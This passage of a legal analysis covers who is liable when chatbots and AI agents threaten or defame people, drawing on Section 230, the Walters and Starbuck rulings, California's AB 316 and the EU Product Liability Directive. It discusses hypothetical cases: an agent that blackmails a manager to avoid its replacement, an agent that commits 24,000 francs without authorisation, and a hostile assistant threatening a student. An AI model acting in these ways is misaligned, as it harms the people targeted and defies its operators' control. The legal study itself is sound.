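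In the leading chatbot cases, companies have not relied on Section 230. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2025) took Character.AI's silence about it as a sign that companies doubt the defense would work. Volokh and Bambauer's *Can AI Libel You?* says that Section 230 gives no protection for AI-generated content.

Rulings about AI on social media differ because the companies used AI for different purposes. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, describes a 2024 decision that X did not lose its Section 230 immunity by using AI to moderate posts. In two cases against Meta, the same federal district court found that a service might lose that immunity by using AI to improve fraudulent advertisements. According to Finnegan, another law firm, the judge in the later case, from 2026, wrote that the allegations, if proved, would "disrobe Meta of Section 230 immunity". Baran, Kim and Halberstadter stress that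 the judge had only assumed the allegations to be true. The Meta rulings are the better guide to threats by chatbots, because a chatbot that composes a threat contributes far more to the harm than a tool that improves someone else's advertisement.

A company with a good defence under Section 230 may now have to wait longer for an appeal court to hear it. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit refused to hear Meta's appeals before the trial court had finished with the case. Techdirt objects that Section 230 is valuable because it ends bad lawsuits early. The objection has some force, since defending a long case is expensive even for the winner. But trial judges can still use Section 230 to dismiss a claim at the start.

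### What the defamation cases decided

Defamation is the closest thing to a body of decided law on harmful AI statements. The Supreme Court has set minimum levels of fault for it. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person normally has to prove only negligence.

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation, but Walters had nothing to do with the suit. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, the Georgia court first let Walters's claim against OpenAI proceed, then considered OpenAI's request for judgment without a trial after the two sides had exchanged evidence.

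OpenAI won in May 2025. The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the accusation as fact, partly because of the warnings Riehl had seen. Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault for promoting ChatGPT for research while knowing that it made things up. This did not establish actual malice, because Walters had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. The reasoning is directly relevant to a developer that knows only how often its model threatens people overall.

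The next major ruling, the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), went the other way. Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss a claim by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who alleges that Google's chatbots invented sexual assaults, a criminal record and a shooting. He had complained publicly about an earlier Google chatbot in 2023, and Google's lawyers received two letters from him in July and August 2025. All 22 statements in the lawsuit came after those letters.

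Google pointed to its warnings about accuracy. Adams would not consider their effect without evidence of what the users had seen. Henderson and colleagues had already doubted that such warnings would help unless they led readers to disbelieve the answer, and noted that OpenAI promised "Instant Answers" in its app listing.

The Delaware Superior Court's ruling is a weak precedent on the facts, because in Delaware a claim needs only to be possible at this stage, not probable. The court accepted for now the chatbot's own statement that it had told false stories about Starbuck to 2,843,917 people, but a chatbot that invents criminal records could easily have invented that number too. Starbuck must eventually prove that the people at Google who were responsible for the output acted with actual malice. The letters are his best evidence, because they could show that those people knew about the false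 stories about him, and not only that chatbots make mistakes in general.

The lesson about notice is the most useful one for threats. A company that knows its agent has threatened a particular person and leaves it running unchanged is much easier to hold responsible for the next message. Notice helps less when a threat happens only once. False stories about a well-known man can recur for years, which gives him time to complain and the company time to respond, but the student may receive only one threat, before she has anything to complain about.

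Other differences between defamation and threats help the target of a threat. A defamatory statement must reach somebody other than the person it describes, so Starbuck could not sue over answers that only he saw, but a threat can do all its harm in a private chat. Warnings about accuracy are also a poor defence, because a threat isn't mainly a report of facts that the reader can check. Fiction is treated in much the same way in both areas. Henderson and colleagues compare asking what crimes a man has committed with asking for a story in which he commits a robbery. The person who asked for the story knows it is fiction, so showing it to her doesn't defame him.

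The biggest difference between defamation and threat claims favours the companies. A private person can win a defamation case by proving negligence, and the law presumes that some accusations, including those of serious crimes, harm a person's reputation. A threatened person may have to prove recklessness, severe distress or physical injury. The student could therefore find it easier to sue if the assistant falsely tells her teacher that she is a thief than if it tells her that it is coming to hurt her.

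### Two laws on autonomous systems

California's AB 316 has been in force since January 2026. As Yao explains, it prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The law doesn't make the defendant liable. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another party was more to blame, and the claimant must still prove whatever fault the claim requires. For example, a company sued over an agent's blackmail could still argue that nobody at the company intended extortion.

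The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

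The directive counts "medically recognised damage to psychological health" as personal injury. If the hostile assistant's message leaves the student with an anxiety disorder that a doctor diagnoses, she can claim without having been physically hurt, but a frightening evening alone is not enough. The directive also does not compensate purely financial loss, so the manager could not use it to recover his salary if the agent exposed him and he lost his job.

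European courts will face a version of the problem in Garcia. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files, such as e-books. A developer might argue that a chatbot's reply is content of this kind. That is probably wrong, because the reply results from how the software works, unlike the text of an e-book, which its author put there. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, which for an essay checker includes not threatening its users.

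### Proposals for agents

Yao wants courts to use an agent's logs to find where it departed from what its user had authorised. The approach borrows from the law on people who work for others. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and while he slept it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. Because the agent chose how to pursue the man's goal, Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. On this view, responsibility shifts towards the companies that let the agent make such commitments without asking.

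An agent may also adopt a goal that no human gave it. Yao compares this to an employee's "frolic", the traditional legal term for abandoning the job to pursue private ends. The employee, not the employer, is liable for a frolic. Because an AI agent can't pay damages, Yao would make its developer strictly liable for a defective design.

The blackmailing agent's motive could affect who is liable. If it wanted to avoid replacement for its own sake, it was pursuing a new goal, and the developer pays. If it wanted to stay in service so that it could keep handling the email, blackmail was an unauthorised means to the company's goal, and the company that deployed it may share the blame. The logs might contain a sentence supporting either motive, but a model's written reasoning is an unreliable record of what drove its behaviour, so liability should not depend on which motive the agent wrote down.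 A court could rely more safely on the logged permissions, warnings and approvals.

Yao also proposes a standard of care for developers. An agent should get confirmation before high-risk actions, show how uncertain its advice is, check regularly that it is still doing what the user wants, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. If a company's records are missing, a court could assume they would have counted against it. Confirmation would be the most useful of these measures against threats, because a person would see the email before the target did. But the agent would need to reliably recognise threatening emails as high-risk, because people asked to approve every message would soon click "yes" without reading.

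Henderson and colleagues similarly suggested dropping the state-of-mind requirement for defamation by AI, judging the system's design objectively and protecting companies that follow recognised good practice. For threats, good practice might include testing whether the system makes them unprompted and acting quickly on complaints. The protection would have to depend on practices that reduce threats. Otherwise companies might rely on what Henderson and colleagues call boilerplate, telling users not to trust the system instead of making it safer.

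Claims Journal (2026) reports that Delaware officials want to create a legal structure, the AIC, that would give corporate personhood to firms that AI systems run autonomously. A threatened person could then sue the firm itself. But unless the law required the firm to carry insurance or hold capital, it might be unable to pay damages, and its owners could be harder to hold liable than before.

### Who is exposed in the five cases

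In the drafted-letter case, the tenant is by far the person most likely to be held liable. He wanted the threat and sent the letter, so he faces prosecution and a claim by the landlord. The chatbot's developer and deployer will probably not be liable. They knew at most that some users ask for such letters, and a court may treat the tenant's decision to send the letter as the real cause of the harm.

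The developer and deployer are the only realistic defendants for the hostile assistant's message. Negligence and product liability are the most suitable claims, and the case against the deployer is stronger if it had received complaints and done nothing. But an American student who was badly frightened and not otherwise injured may recover nothing. A European student with a diagnosed psychological injury has a better chance of compensation if the system is new enough for the directive to apply.

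In the case of the blackmailing agent, the company that gave it the mailbox is the most exposed to liability, followed closely by the developer. The company will blame the developer for a model that resorts to blackmail, and the developer will blame the company for giving the agent open-ended instructions and access to everyone's secrets. Under AB 316, neither can avoid liability just by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. Neither is likely to be convicted of extortion, because nobody at either company intended the blackmail. The manager's lie about his degree won't excuse the blackmail, but it may reduce what a jury awards him.

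The horror-story villain's threat exposes hardly anyone to liability. The user asked for the scene, the First Amendment argument is at its strongest, and no reasonable reader in her position would expect a real man on the stairs. The developer is more exposed if she told the system to stop and it continued, or if she is a young child using a service that claims to be suitable for children.

The debt caller's target has the clearest claim of the five. Debt-collection law doesn't require her to prove what anyone at the collection company knew, so the company would mainly have to rely on the defence for genuine errors. Its managers may escape prosecution if they were unaware of the risk. The developer may escape too if it supplied a general-purpose voice model with adequate warnings. It would find this harder if it sold the agent specifically for collecting debts and had never tested what it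 told people who couldn't pay.
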